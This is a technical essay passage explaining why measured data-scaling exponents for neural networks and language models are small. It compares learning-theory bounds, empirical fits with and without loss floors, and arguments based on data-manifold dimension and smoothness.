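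Kabashima and Shinomoto (1992), in *Learning Curves for Error Minimum and Maximum Likelihood Algorithms*, found that when a learner minimises its number of training mistakes, its error approaches the lowest error as n^(−2/3). The Tsybakov condition gives the same exponent when the label probability passes smoothly through one half. This exponent and the earlier ones are all at least 1/2.

### The λ/n law and its range

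Counting parameters overstates the complexity of a neural network, because many parameter settings compute the same function. If the output weight of a hidden unit is zero, for example, its input weights have no effect. For such models, Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory (SLT) replaces M/2 with the learning coefficient λ. The settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum have a volume proportional to ε^λ, up to logarithmic factors. In an ordinary model, these settings form an ellipsoid with a radius proportional to √ε in each of M directions, so λ = M/2. When many settings are equivalent, the volume is larger and λ is smaller. The excess cross-entropy of Bayesian learning is then about λ/n for large n.

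Watanabe's law is asymptotic, but *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) derives a related finite-sample guarantee that depends on the model and loss only through λ. The guarantee applies to parameters drawn at random from a Gibbs posterior, which gives more weight to parameters with low training loss.

One objection is that λ may describe only sample sizes that nobody can reach. *Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it* considers a network with one input, 128 hidden units, no biases and 256 parameters in total, which has to learn the zero function. Setting all 128 output weights to zero solves the task whatever the input weights are, and λ is 64 instead of the 128 of an ordinary model with as many parameters. The network's functions break down into components of increasing complexity, and the later ones contribute very little. A component that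 adds much less than 1/n to the loss makes no difference with n examples, so the network behaves as if it had only a few degrees of freedom. A heuristic argument and a sampling experiment (of a kind that the post describes as finicky) suggest that the effective λ grows roughly as (ln n)². It would reach 64 only at a sample size roughly exponential in the size of the model.

The objection applies much more to the constant than to the exponent. If λ is proportional to (ln n)², the slope of λ/n on logarithmic axes has magnitude 1 − 2/ln n, or about 0.86 at a million examples. An exponent of 0.1 would require the effective λ to grow as n^0.9.

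### How a 1/n law can give a small exponent

Such growth is possible if no model of fixed size is good enough. Suppose that reaching an excess error of ε takes a model of complexity ε^(−k), and that the estimation error is the complexity divided by n. Then

total excess error ≈ ε + ε^(−k)/n

A small ε makes the first term small but requires a complex model, which increases the second. Up to a constant, the best choice makes the two terms equal:

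ε = ε^(−k)/n, that is, ε = n^(−1/(k+1))

For k = 9 the exponent is 0.1, so halving the error takes 2^10 = 1,024 times as much data and a model 2^9 = 512 times as complex. At each fixed complexity the estimation error still falls as 1/n, but the complexity has to grow as n^0.9.

If we start from the slower 1/√n law, the balance becomes ε = √(ε^(−k)/n) and the exponent is 1/(k + 2), or 1/11 instead of 1/10. The choice between the two laws changes the exponent by a factor of two for a fixed class, but it makes little difference for a growing class when k is large.

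However, a growing model is not enough to make the rate slower than 1/n. Jeon and Van Roy (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Foundations for Neural Scaling Laws*, prove a bound of this type in which complexity is the amount of information that a restricted model contains about the true one. In their example, an infinitely wide network generates the labels, and the learner uses a network of finite width w. The approximation error is proportional to 1/w, but the information grows only logarithmically with w, because a limited number of the true network's units account for most of its output. So k is effectively zero, and the bound falls as 1/n up to logarithms, even though the learner's network grows nearly in proportion to the data. The exponent depends on how much the learner has to find out, which can be far less than the number of parameters suggests.

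### The size of a teacher network

Dziugaite and Roy (2025), in *The Size of Teachers as a Measure of Data Complexity*, obtain power laws in this way for neural networks. They use a PAC-Bayes bound, which is a PAC bound for a learner that draws its model at random. The bound requires a prior, a probability distribution over models that does not depend on the data. In the simplest case, the logarithm of one over the prior probability of a good model replaces ln|H| in the finite-class bounds.

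They start from a result by Buzaglo and colleagues in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (2024). Imagine drawing the weights of a large "student" network at random until it fits all the training data. Suppose that a smaller "teacher" network with m weights, each of which can take Q values, would label every input correctly. A random student computes the same function as the teacher with a probability of at least about Q^(−m), with only a weak dependence on the student's width. With probability at least 1 − δ,

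error ≤ (m·ln Q + ln(1/δ))/n

If the teacher has 10,000 weights, each with 16 possible values, a million examples guarantee an error below 2.8%, however many weights the student has. Dziugaite and Roy object that perfect teachers do not exist in practice and that a 1/n rate is faster than the measured scaling laws.

They therefore define C(ε) as the number of weights in the smallest network whose error is within ε of the lowest possible. The student is now a draw from a Gibbs posterior and no longer has to fit every example. If the lowest possible error is zero, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the bound is

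error ≤ the smallest value, over all ε, of ε + √(ε·C(ε)/n)

If C(ε) grows as ε^(−k), the bound's terms are equal at ε = n^(−1/(k+1)), as in the simpler calculation. If C(ε) grows only as a power of ln(1/ε), the bound falls as 1/n, up to logarithmic factors. If C(ε) grows exponentially in a power of 1/ε, the bound falls only as a power of 1/ln n. For k = 9, Dziugaite and Roy evaluate the bound numerically for up to about 10^20 examples and find a slope of −0.100, while the best teacher grows roughly as n^0.9.

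The bound applies only loosely to real training, because it requires weights with a limited number of values and describes random draws instead of gradient descent. In a test on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, a teacher with three hidden units had an error of 14.5%. The corresponding bound on the student's error would be 37.4%, provided that rounding the teacher's weights to four bits did no harm, which Dziugaite and Roy had not checked.

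They also use the theorem in reverse, treating a measured exponent as evidence about the complexity of the data. If the measured error falls more slowly than n^(−1/(k+1)), they infer that C(ε) must grow faster than ε^(−k). This inference assumes that trained networks do at least as well as the random draws in the theorem. If the networks do worse, the slow curve may reflect the training method instead.

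### Bounds for language models

*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) proves a bound of the same family for large language models. In earlier bounds, each example was a whole document. Since language models have hundreds of times more parameters than training documents, a useful bound required compressing the model more than a hundredfold, which ruined its performance. In the newer bound, each example is a token (a word or piece of a word). The bound limits the model's expected prediction error when every context in the training text stays fixed and only the next token is redrawn, so it does not cover new documents.

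With high probability, the loss on such fresh tokens exceeds the training loss by no more than a computable gap. The guarantee applies to a copy of the model with rounded parameters, whose predictions include a small share of uniform guessing. For a typical model with 20 training tokens per parameter and three bits per parameter, Finzi and colleagues put the gap at about 1.8 nats per token (a nat is about 1.44 bits). The training loss is around 2 nats and uniform guessing gives a loss of about 11, so the bound is far from vacuous, though the gap is almost as large as the training loss.

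The bound was evaluated on the Pythia models, a public family with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, excluding the largest model because rounding failed on it. The bound became tighter as the models grew, but the improvement came from its smaller terms. Its largest term is proportional to the model's size in bits divided by the number of training tokens, so it stays constant with fixed precision and a fixed 20 tokens per parameter.

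A second version of the bound measures the information in a model by how much its loss fell during training. For each token, it subtracts the loss at the end of training from the loss when the model first trained on it, then adds up these differences. If the loss follows E + A·n^(−α), this sum grows as n^(1−α), so the information per token falls as n^(−α). The gap then falls at least as fast as n^(−α/2). With α = 0.37, the value Finzi and colleagues use, the exponent is about 0.19. They suspect that a better proof would raise the exponent to α. At the sizes tested, this version is looser than the first, but it keeps improving with scale.

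Neither version predicts α, because the first does not involve it and the second takes it from measured loss curves. Both bound only the difference between training loss and loss on fresh tokens. When a model sees each token once, this difference is very small, and most of the improvement with scale appears as lower training loss. Finzi and colleagues do not explain why the training loss falls as it does.

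### Measuring k independently

The growing-complexity argument explains an exponent only if k can be found without using the learning curve. C(ε) is hard to measure directly because that would require searching all networks of each size. Any trained network gives an upper limit on C(ε), but a smaller one might reach the same error.

Estimating the information from the training curve cannot settle the question either. If the information grows as n^(1−α) while the excess error falls as n^(−α), then k = (1 − α)/α, so 1/(k + 1) equals α whatever the value of α. For α = 0.37, k is about 1.7, but this value is derived entirely from the curve.

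The size exponent, a, offers a better test because it is measured separately. If the excess loss with ample data falls as M^(−a), reaching ε takes ε^(−1/a) parameters. Treating the number of parameters as the complexity gives k = 1/a and a data exponent of a/(1 + a). In the fit that Finzi and colleagues use, the size exponent is similar to the data exponent of 0.37, so the formula gives a data exponent of about 0.27, which is too low. The two values are still compatible, because the argument gives only an upper bound on the error and because networks may contain less information than their parameter count allows. Even if the values matched, the formula would only derive one measured exponent from another. Explaining both requires a value of k that comes from the data or the task, without fitting models of increasing size.

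## Measured learning curves of neural networks

Hestness and colleagues at Baidu used about 50 years of GPU time to measure learning curves in four domains: German-to-English translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. Earlier theory had led them to expect exponents of 0.5 or 1. In each domain they shuffled a large training set and took successively larger subsets, each about twice the size of the last, over two to three orders of magnitude. For each subset they searched for the network size that did best on a fixed validation set, so the points on one curve come from different networks, which grow with the data.

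| Task | Network | Measure | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | LSTM with attention | Wrong tokens | 0.128 |
| Text, word by word | LSTM | Cross-entropy | 0.066 |
| Text, word by word | Recurrent highway network | Cross-entropy | 0.070 |
| Text, character by character | Recurrent highway network | Cross-entropy | 0.094 |
| Images | ResNet | Wrong class | 0.309 |
| Images | ResNet | Cross-entropy | 0.350 |
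| Images | ResNet | Right class not among top five guesses | 0.488 |
| Speech | Deep Speech 2 | Wrong characters | 0.299 |
| Speech | Attention model | Wrong characters | 0.296 |

The three image rows come from the same kind of network and the same pictures, so the choice of error measure alone moves the exponent from 0.31 to 0.49. A coin example shows how this can happen. If a learner estimates a fair coin's probability of heads from n tosses, the average absolute error is about 1/√(2πn), as Hestness and colleagues prove in an appendix. The average squared error of the same estimate is 1/(4n), so squaring the error doubles the exponent from 1/2 to 1.

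Better networks and training methods moved the curves down but did not make them steeper. LSTMs and recurrent highway networks, which both read text in sequence but differ considerably in internal structure, had nearly equal exponents. Changing the optimiser lowered the loss of the character models by about 5% but changed the exponent only from 0.094 to 0.095. The two speech models also had similar exponents. Hestness and colleagues suspected that the exponent depends on the problem or the data, and reported finding nothing else that affected it. There is at least one exception. In *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, the exponent for image networks rose with network width up to a critical width.

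The experiment also allows a rough check of the growing-complexity argument, by which an exponent of α requires model complexity to grow as n^(1−α). The predicted growth for the word models is n^0.93, but the best number of parameters grew only as n^0.69. For the image models, the predicted growth is between n^0.65 and n^0.69, and the measured growth was n^0.57. The number of parameters is a crude measure of complexity, and the exponents come from curves with no error floor subtracted. Subtracting one would raise α and bring the predicted growth closer to the measured values.

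### Fixed and growing translation models

For translation, Hestness and colleagues also tried to reproduce the setting of the theorems, in which the model class stays fixed. They trained two networks, with 17 million and 48 million parameters, on every subset. To each curve they fitted a power law plus a constant, which represents the error at which the network runs out of capacity. The fits were off by less than 0.6%, with exponents of 0.360 and 0.300. When they instead took the best network at each data size, the straight part of the curve was longer and the exponent was only about 0.128, a figure they describe as a forward projection.

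The larger exponents describe how fast a network approaches its own plateau, while the smaller one describes the raw error, including any part that no network can remove. A fixed network's plateau flattens its raw error curve, just as irreducible error does. The combined curve follows the lower edge of many such curves, switching to a larger network's curve as each one flattens.

Even an exponent of 0.36 is below 0.5. Hestness and colleagues point out that they could not control the data distribution or ensure that the class contained a correct model. Rosenfeld (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Deep Learning*, met the second condition by training a teacher network on one part of CIFAR-10, using it to label the images in the other part, and training student networks of various sizes on those labels. The larger students could represent the teacher exactly, which makes this the realisable case. The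 error stopped falling with network size before the students were as large as the teacher. Rosenfeld concluded that other sources of error keep networks far above the lowest attainable error even when the labels contain no noise.

### Exponents for large language models

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* reports a data exponent of 0.095. Kaplan and colleagues trained a transformer with roughly 700 million parameters on subsets of a 23-billion-token collection of web text, and stopped each run when the test loss no longer fell. They fitted a power law with no constant term. A joint fit to many model and data sizes gave 0.103.

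Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 transformers with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and did include a floor. Their fit is

loss = 1.69 + 406.4·M^(−0.34) + 410.7·n^(−0.28)

Hoffmann and colleagues also give a theoretical expectation for each term. The constant should be the entropy of text. The second term is the approximation error of a network with M parameters, which should fall as 1/√M according to a result for two-layer networks. The third is the gap between the trained network and the best network of its size. Because training stops after a single pass over the data, they treat this gap as the error of an optimisation method that has taken a limited number of noisy steps. In general, the error of such methods can fall no faster than 1/√n. This is the same rate as in VC theory,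 but here it comes from optimisation theory. An exponent of 0.28 is consistent with this limit because it means a slower fall than 1/√n, but the theory does not predict 0.28 specifically.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI soon revised this estimate in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024). They recovered 240 of the runs from the positions and colours of the points in a published figure. Fitting the same formula, they obtained a data exponent of 0.37, with a standard error of 0.02, and a floor of 1.82. Their fit was closer than the original for 90% of the runs. They calculated that confidence intervals as narrow as the original ones would have required about 600,000 training runs.

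The new value is also sensitive to the choice of runs. The fit excludes five runs with very few tokens per parameter, whose losses were unusually high. Including them raises the exponent to 0.45 (standard error 0.05). Halving the part of the loss that more data can remove takes 12 times as much data at an exponent of 0.28, 6.5 times at 0.37 and 4.7 times at 0.45.

### How the floor changes the exponent

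Exponents of 0.095, 0.28 and 0.37 look incompatible, but over much of the measured range they describe nearly the same curve. Suppose the network is so large that the term for its size disappears, and the data grow from 1 billion to 10 billion tokens. The power law without a floor lowers the loss by 20%. The formula of Hoffmann and colleagues lowers it from 2.93 to 2.34, which is also 20%, and the refit from 2.88 to 2.28, or 21%. (The comparison is rough, since the texts and tokens differ and Hoffmann and colleagues used no fewer than 5 billion tokens.)

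The formulas' predictions diverge only at larger sample sizes. Between 10 billion and 1 trillion tokens, they predict reductions of 35%, 20% and 16%. A theory that predicts an exponent of 0.095 and one that predicts 0.37 could therefore both agree with the early measurements, depending on what each assumes about the entropy of text.

### Limited data and ample computing power

In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) cite figures of about fourfold annual growth in computing power for training and about 3% in the supply of web text. They therefore asked how low the loss can go when data are limited and computing power is not. Their setup is closer to the classical question than single-pass training is, because the learner can extract as much as possible from a fixed sample.

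In one study, networks with 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters were trained on 200 million to 1.6 billion tokens, passing over the same text repeatedly. With the usual settings, too many passes or parameters eventually raised the test loss. Weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero during training, prevented this, but the largest networks needed about 30 times the usual amount. At 200 million tokens, the usual settings gave a loss of 3.75. With strong weight decay, the loss approached an estimated limit of 3.43 as the network grew, and averaging the outputs of many networks lowered this estimate to 3.17.

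Kim and colleagues repeated the procedure at four data sizes. All three methods had data exponents between 0.23 and 0.24 and floors between 1.89 and 1.96. Better methods lowered the curve without changing its slope, as with the architectures that Hestness and colleagues compared. But each fit estimates three unknowns from four points, most of which are themselves extrapolations, and Kim and colleagues expect the results to be noisy.

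Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, ran a similar experiment on 100 to 400 million tokens and arrived at a much smaller exponent. They reject the additive formula for such training because it makes the benefit of extra data the same for networks of every size. In their runs, larger networks benefited more. They propose

loss = E + (A·M^(−ρ) + B·n^(−ρ/(1+a)))^(a/ρ)

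where ρ controls how sharply the curve passes from being limited by parameters to being limited by data. With unlimited parameters the data exponent is a/(1 + a), the same relation that follows from treating the number of parameters as the complexity of the model. Here the formula imposes it, so the good fit lends the relation only indirect support. Fitted to the smaller data sizes, the formula predicted the losses at 400 million tokens with a typical error of 0.006, compared with 0.031 for the additive one.

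For an unlimited network, with n in billions of tokens, their fit to all the data is

loss = 0.306 + 2.249·n^(−0.125)

Taken literally, this fit implies that halving the excess loss requires 256 times as much data, whereas the exponents of Kim and colleagues imply about 18 to 20 times. Most of the difference again comes from the floor, since the slopes of the raw loss at 200 million tokens are similar, about 0.11 in one experiment and 0.10 in the other. A floor of 0.306 is also hard to believe as the entropy of text, because the other estimates lie between about 1.4 and 2. A formula can predict nearby losses very well and still give a poor estimate of the exponent.

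The most recent estimate from single-pass training is much higher, at 0.435 (95% confidence interval 0.40 to 0.47). It comes from networks of 14 to 600 million parameters in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis, 2026). The last column of the table below gives the raw-loss slope that each fit implies for a network of unlimited size. The slope applies to the range from 1 to 10 billion tokens, except in the two limited-data experiments, where it applies at 200 million.

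| Source | Passes over the data | Floor | Data exponent | Slope of raw loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* | Until test loss stops falling | None | 0.095 | 0.10 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | One | 1.69 | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | One | 1.82 | 0.37 | 0.10 |
| Kim and colleagues | Many | 1.89–1.96 | 0.23–0.24 | 0.10 |
| Xu and colleagues | Many | 0.31 | 0.125 | 0.11 |
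| Qin and colleagues | One | 1.35 | 0.435 | 0.21 |

Five of the six slopes are close to 0.1, although the exponents range from 0.095 to 0.37. The sixth slope is about twice as steep, and the floor cannot explain the difference.

### Examples and optimisation steps

One likely reason for the steeper curve is the number of training steps. In a single pass with a fixed batch size, doubling the data also doubles the number of weight updates. Qin and colleagues used batches of about 2 million tokens, so their smallest training sets, of 30 million tokens, allowed only about 14 updates. Even a billion tokens allowed fewer than 500. A network that has barely begun to train has a high loss for reasons other than a lack of examples, which makes the left end of the curve too high and the whole curve too steep.

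The exponent for training steps can be very different from the exponent for training examples. When Kaplan and colleagues had ample data and varied the length of training, the gap between a network's loss and its eventual loss fell as the number of steps to the power −0.76. An exponent measured in single-pass training may therefore combine a steep effect of longer training with a shallow effect of more data. Classical theorems cover only the effect of more data, because they assume that the learner finds the best model for its sample.

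The learning rate sets the size of each update, and engineers usually reduce it gradually over a training run. Hoffmann and colleagues found that a network does worse if this schedule is much longer than the run. Intermediate losses from one long run therefore overstate the loss achievable at small n, so an accurate single-pass curve needs a separate run for each sample size.

Repeated passes separate the number of updates from the number of examples, but then the curve depends on how the researchers control overfitting. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, describe this with an extra term in the additive formula. In its simplest form the term is

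P·R·M/n

where R is the number of passes after the first, n counts only distinct tokens and P is a constant. Larger networks and smaller samples thus make repetition more harmful. In their experiments, strong weight decay reduced P by about 70%. Two groups could use the same text and the same network and still measure different curves because they chose different numbers of passes or different weight decay.

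### Where the 1/n rate appears

When the data far outnumber the parameters, the error of a fixed network approaches its plateau at the classical 1/n rate. Bahri and colleagues call this the variance-limited regime.

The argument resembles the earlier one about random shifts in the trained parameters. Training depends on averages over the sample, such as the average gradient of the loss. These differ from their values with unlimited data by random amounts with mean zero and variance proportional to 1/n. If the test loss after training depends smoothly on these averages, the first-order effects again cancel, leaving a gap proportional to 1/n between the expected test loss and its value with unlimited data. In this version, training does not have to find the best parameters, but the training procedure must stay the same as n grows. Bahri and colleagues do not prove the result for training on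 small random batches, but they expect it to hold there if the batch size and other settings stay fixed.

The predicted exponent of 1 was tested by training networks with only about 1,000 parameters on much larger samples of standard datasets. Each update used the whole sample, and the results were averaged over many random subsets. The measured exponents were close to 1 for fully connected and convolutional networks, across different datasets and two loss functions.

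This result also supports a guess in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. The joint formula there has the form

loss = (X + c/n)^α

where X depends only on the size of the network and c is a constant. When c/n is much larger than X, the loss falls as n^(−α), with α about 0.1. When c/n is much smaller, the loss is approximately X^α + α·X^(α−1)·c/n, so the gap to the plateau falls as 1/n. Kaplan and colleagues chose the formula partly to obtain this behaviour, but wrote that they would not be very confident of it without empirical confirmation. With their fitted constants, the change occurs at about 5 billion tokens for a network with a billion parameters.

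The fixed translation models had exponents of only 0.36 and 0.30, probably because they were not in this regime. The smaller one had 17 million parameters and was trained on at most 130 million tokens, or about eight per parameter. Error was also measured as the share of wrong tokens, which jumps when a prediction changes, whereas the argument requires a smooth loss.

### Why large models are trained outside this regime

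Staying with one network until its loss levels off wastes computing power. The cost of training is roughly proportional to M·n, so a slightly larger network costs no more if n shrinks by the same factor. At the best division of a fixed budget, the gain from the extra parameters just cancels the harm from the lost data. In the additive formula this happens when

a·A·M^(−a) = α·B·n^(−α)

The refit gives a = 0.35 and α = 0.37, so the data term and the size term are nearly equal at the optimum. For Chinchilla, which Hoffmann and colleagues trained with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens, each term is about 0.08. In the variance-limited regime, the data term would be much smaller than the size term, and a developer would do better spending the same budget on a larger network. As budgets increase, the best M and n grow in roughly equal proportion, so the network never settles near a fixed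 plateau.

Some developers train small models on far more data, up to about 2,000 tokens per parameter according to Kim and colleagues, because small models are cheaper to run. Such models come closer to the conditions for a 1/n rate. But if they make a single pass over the data, the number of updates grows with n, whereas the argument for a 1/n rate requires a fixed training procedure. Bahri and colleagues place most practical training nearer to another regime, which they call resolution-limited, where the exponent is usually below 1 and depends on the data.

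## The argument that data dimension sets the exponent

In the resolution-limited regime, either the data or the parameters are effectively unlimited, and the other limits how finely the network can resolve the function it has to learn. *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* traces the exponent there to the intrinsic dimension d, the number of coordinates needed to locate a data point within the set where the data lie. An image of a handwritten digit may have 784 pixels, but digits occupy a small part of the set of possible images, and a few properties such as slant and stroke width may account for most of the variation among them. Mathematicians call a smooth set of this kind a manifold. Liu (2023), in *Neural Scaling Laws by Data Manifold Dimensions*, gives the example of a flat sheet rolled up in three-dimensional space. Each point has three coordinates, but two are enough to locate it on the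 sheet, so d is 2.

### From distance to error

Suppose that n examples lie scattered evenly over a d-dimensional set of volume 1. A ball of radius r around a new point has a volume proportional to r^d, so it contains about n·r^d examples, leaving out constants. The nearest example is at about the radius where this number reaches 1:

n·r^d = 1, that is, r = n^(−1/d)

In d dimensions, halving the typical distance from a new point to the nearest training example takes 2^d times as many examples, which is twice as many on a line and 65,536 times as many in 16 dimensions. With a million examples, the nearest one is typically less than a thousandth of a side length away in a square and roughly half a side length away in a 16-dimensional cube.

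Suppose the true function F is Lipschitz, meaning that its value changes by at most c times the distance moved. A nearest-neighbour learner, which copies the value at the closest example, is then wrong by at most about c·n^(−1/d). Its squared error is at most about c²·n^(−2/d), so the exponent is 2/d. The learner's predictions are constant in the region around each example and jump at the boundaries between regions.

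Joining neighbouring examples with straight pieces does better than the staircase if the slope of F also changes at a limited rate. In one dimension, a straight line across a gap of width r misses F by at most r²/8 times the largest second derivative. In d dimensions the error is again proportional to r², so the squared error is proportional to r⁴, or n^(−4/d). For d = 16, the exponent is 0.125 for the staircase and 0.25 for the straight pieces, so halving the squared error takes 256 times as much data with the staircase and 16 times as much with the straight pieces.

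Liu's general formula for the exponent is p(j + 1)/d, where j is the degree of the polynomial pieces and p is the power to which the error measure raises the deviation. The formula requires F to be sufficiently smooth. The exponent is smallest, at 1/d, for a piecewise-constant approximation (j = 0) with absolute error (p = 1). Under mild assumptions, 1/d is also the exponent for the share of wrong labels from a nearest-neighbour classifier, which errs mainly on points within about n^(−1/d) of a boundary between two classes.

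### The version for parameters

Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, applied this reasoning to the number of parameters, M, with unlimited data. Cut a d-dimensional cube of side 1 into small cubes of side h, and let the model predict one constant in each. The number of small cubes, and so of parameters, is

M = h^(−d), that is, h = M^(−1/d)

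F varies within a small cube by an amount proportional to h, so the squared error is proportional to h², or M^(−2/d). If the model instead fits a linear function in each cube, the squared error is proportional to h⁴, or M^(−4/d). A linear function needs d + 1 parameters per cube instead of one, but this changes only the constant factor.

The linear case matters because many networks compute piecewise linear functions. Their only nonlinear step, the ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. Such a network can have far more linear pieces than parameters, but Sharma and Kaplan argue that M still determines the resolution because the network cannot adjust all the pieces independently. The exponent is also the same for cross-entropy as for squared error. When predicted probabilities are close to the true ones, cross-entropy exceeds the entropy of the data by an amount approximately quadratic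 in the difference between them, so this excess falls at the same rate as squared error.

They therefore predict a size exponent of about 4/d. For the language models with a size exponent of 0.076, the formula gives a dimension of about 53. The argument would also explain why power laws extend over such long ranges. If d is 16, making the sides of the cubes ten times shorter takes 10^16 times as many parameters, so every network that anyone could build falls within a modest range of resolutions. Different architectures would have similar exponents because they learn from data of the same dimension.

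The dimension d in the formula depends on the task as well as the data, and may also depend on the architecture. Sharma and Kaplan define the manifold by the features that matter for the task, so a classifier may need fewer dimensions than a model that generates whole images. This makes d hard to specify in advance. They point out that the theory would be tautological for real data unless d could be measured without using the scaling exponent. They measure it from distances between a trained network's internal representations of different inputs.

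### What the two theorems prove

Bahri and colleagues prove one theorem for data and one for parameters. The theorem for data assumes that the trained network f agrees with F at all n training points, that neither function changes faster than a fixed multiple of distance, and that the loss is at most a constant c times the difference between f and F. Let x be a new point and x̂ the nearest training point. Since f and F are equal at x̂, they can differ at x only by as much as they have changed along the way:

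loss at x ≤ c·|f(x) − F(x)| ≤ c·(c₁ + c₂)·|x − x̂|

where c₁ and c₂ limit the steepness of f and F. The average distance to the nearest training point is proportional to n^(−1/d), so the average loss falls at least that fast. The theorem for parameters assumes that a network with M parameters agrees with F at M randomly chosen points. The same proof then gives M^(−1/d).

The exponent in these theorems is 1/d, not 4/d. For squared error, the same argument gives 2/d because the difference between f and F is squared. For d = 16, the exponents are 0.0625 (1/d), 0.125 (2/d) and 0.25 (4/d). The theorems also assume that c₁ stays bounded as n grows. A network can fit every training point and still vary sharply between them, in which case c₁ is so large that the bound is useless.

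The rest of the argument is conjecture, a word Sharma and Kaplan use themselves. Nobody has proved that training makes a network reduce its inputs to d coordinates, or that the network then fits the target as well as the best piecewise linear function with the same resources. It is also a conjecture that the true loss is close to its bound. Bahri and colleagues expect this "generically", meaning for functions without special structure.

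### Why the claim is α ≥ 4/d

An upper limit on the loss is a lower limit on the exponent, so the prediction is α ≥ 4/d. Equality should hold if F depends on all d coordinates and has no particularly simple structure. Suppose instead that there are six coordinates in two groups of three, and F is a function of the first group plus a function of the second. A network can learn the two functions separately, so the exponent is 4/3 instead of 4/6. Sharma and Kaplan conclude that the size of the largest group determines the exponent for such sums.

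Michaud, Liu and Tegmark (2023), in *Precision Machine Learning*, extend this to functions composed of simpler ones. For example, a function of four variables may combine the outputs of two functions that take two variables each:

F(x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄) = F₃(F₁(x₁, x₂), F₂(x₃, x₄))

Each component has only two inputs. If a network approximates the components and combines them correctly, its squared error can fall with an exponent of 4/2 instead of 4/4. The data themselves are four-dimensional, so the faster rate comes from the structure of the target.

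The inequality makes the theory hard to refute because it allows any exponent above 4/d. An exponent clearly below 4/d would count against the theory, though a defender could still blame imperfect training or a target with sharp jumps. *On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents* (2026) also treats the prediction from dimension as a lower bound.

The exponent may also change with scale. Sharma and Kaplan consider a manifold shaped like a pancake, wide in some directions and thin in others. A coarse model doesn't have to resolve the thin directions, but a finer one does, which raises the effective dimension and lowers the exponent. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) therefore defines the dimension at the resolution of the approximation.

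### The objection to the Taylor expansion

To get from a bound to an estimate, Bahri and colleagues expand the loss around the nearest training point in powers of the distance r. The loss is zero at that point and cannot be negative, so for a smooth loss the first nonzero term has a power of at least 2. If that power is m, the loss falls as n^(−m/d). They say m will generically be at least 4 when the network is an accurate piecewise linear approximation.

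Rohin Shah explained the missing first-order term differently in his summary of the argument for the Alignment Newsletter. He wrote that training has minimised the loss at the training point, so the gradient of the loss there must be zero. A reader objected that this confuses two gradients. Training brings the gradient with respect to the network's parameters to zero, but the expansion uses the gradient with respect to the input. Training does not make that gradient zero, because it fixes the network's value at each example but not its slope.

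In the reader's counterexample, the training points are at the whole numbers and all have a target value of zero. The true function could be zero everywhere or a sine curve that crosses zero at every whole number. The training data are the same either way, so the learner returns the same model, say a flat line. If the truth is the sine curve, the absolute error grows in proportion to the distance from each training point, even though the model fits those points perfectly. Shah agreed and withdrew the argument.

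The loss determines how much of the conclusion holds. Suppose the network's slope near a training point is wrong by g, so that its prediction at distance r is off by about g·r. The absolute error then falls only as n^(−1/d). But the squared error is g²·r², which has no first-order term whatever g is, so it falls as n^(−2/d). A later comment on the newsletter made this point, and noted that the original paper's assumptions already imply a loss that behaves like squared error near its minimum. The exponent 2/d therefore follows without Shah's explanation.

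The objection is more serious for 4/d. If g stays the same as the sample grows, the exponent remains 2/d however smooth F is. To reach 4/d, g has to shrink in proportion to r, which takes neighbouring training points as well as the nearest one. A straight line through the correct values at both ends of a gap of width r has the average slope of F across the gap, which differs from the slope at either end by at most r/2 times the largest second derivative. With g proportional to r, the squared error g²·r² is proportional to r⁴. The second-order term of the expansion therefore remains, but its coefficient shrinks as the data become denser.

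Michaud and colleagues confirmed this rate for linear simplex interpolation, which always takes its slopes from neighbouring points. The method divides the input space into triangles, or their higher-dimensional counterparts, with training points at the corners, and fits a linear function to the corner values of each. On noise-free data, its root-mean-square error fell as n^(−2/d), so its squared error fell as n^(−4/d). They measured the error only at points at least 10% of the width of the training region from its edge, because the pieces near the edge are large and fit badly. This leaves about half of a cube in three dimensions, but less than 3% (0.8^16) in 16 dimensions, so the 4/d law for interpolation could be irrelevant to nearly all of the data. Whether trained networks get their slopes right between examples remains an empirical question.

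### Noisy data and Stone's rate

The derivations so far assume that every training value is exactly F(x). If the values contain random noise, copying the nearest example's value also copies its noise. The learner has to average over several examples, including more distant ones.

Suppose it averages within cubes of side h, or fits a polynomial there. If F has s bounded derivatives and the polynomial's degree is high enough, the squared error from smoothing over the cube is proportional to h^(2s). Each cube contains about n·h^d examples, so the squared error from noise is proportional to 1/(n·h^d). Up to constants, the best choice of h again makes the two errors equal:

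h^(2s) = 1/(n·h^d), that is, h = n^(−1/(2s+d))

and the squared error falls as n^(−2s/(2s+d)). Stone (1982), in *Optimal Global Rates of Convergence for Nonparametric Regression*, proved that this is the minimax rate, so no learner can guarantee a faster one for all functions with s derivatives. (Stone's theorem concerns the error before squaring and therefore has half this exponent.) Without noise, the corresponding exponent is 2s/d, which is 2/d for s = 1 and 4/d for s = 2. The following table gives the exponents for d = 16, with the amount of data needed to halve the error in brackets.

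| | s = 1 | s = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No noise, 2s/d | 0.125 (256 times) | 0.25 (16 times) |
| Noise, 2s/(2s + d) | 0.11 (512 times) | 0.20 (32 times) |

Stone's rate is a special case of the earlier argument about growing model complexity. A squared error of ε requires ε^(−d/(2s)) cubes of side ε^(1/(2s)). The complexity exponent k is therefore d/(2s), and the learning rate 1/(k + 1) equals 2s/(2s + d). This means k can be calculated from the dimension of the data and the smoothness of the target, if both can be measured, instead of being inferred from the learning curve.

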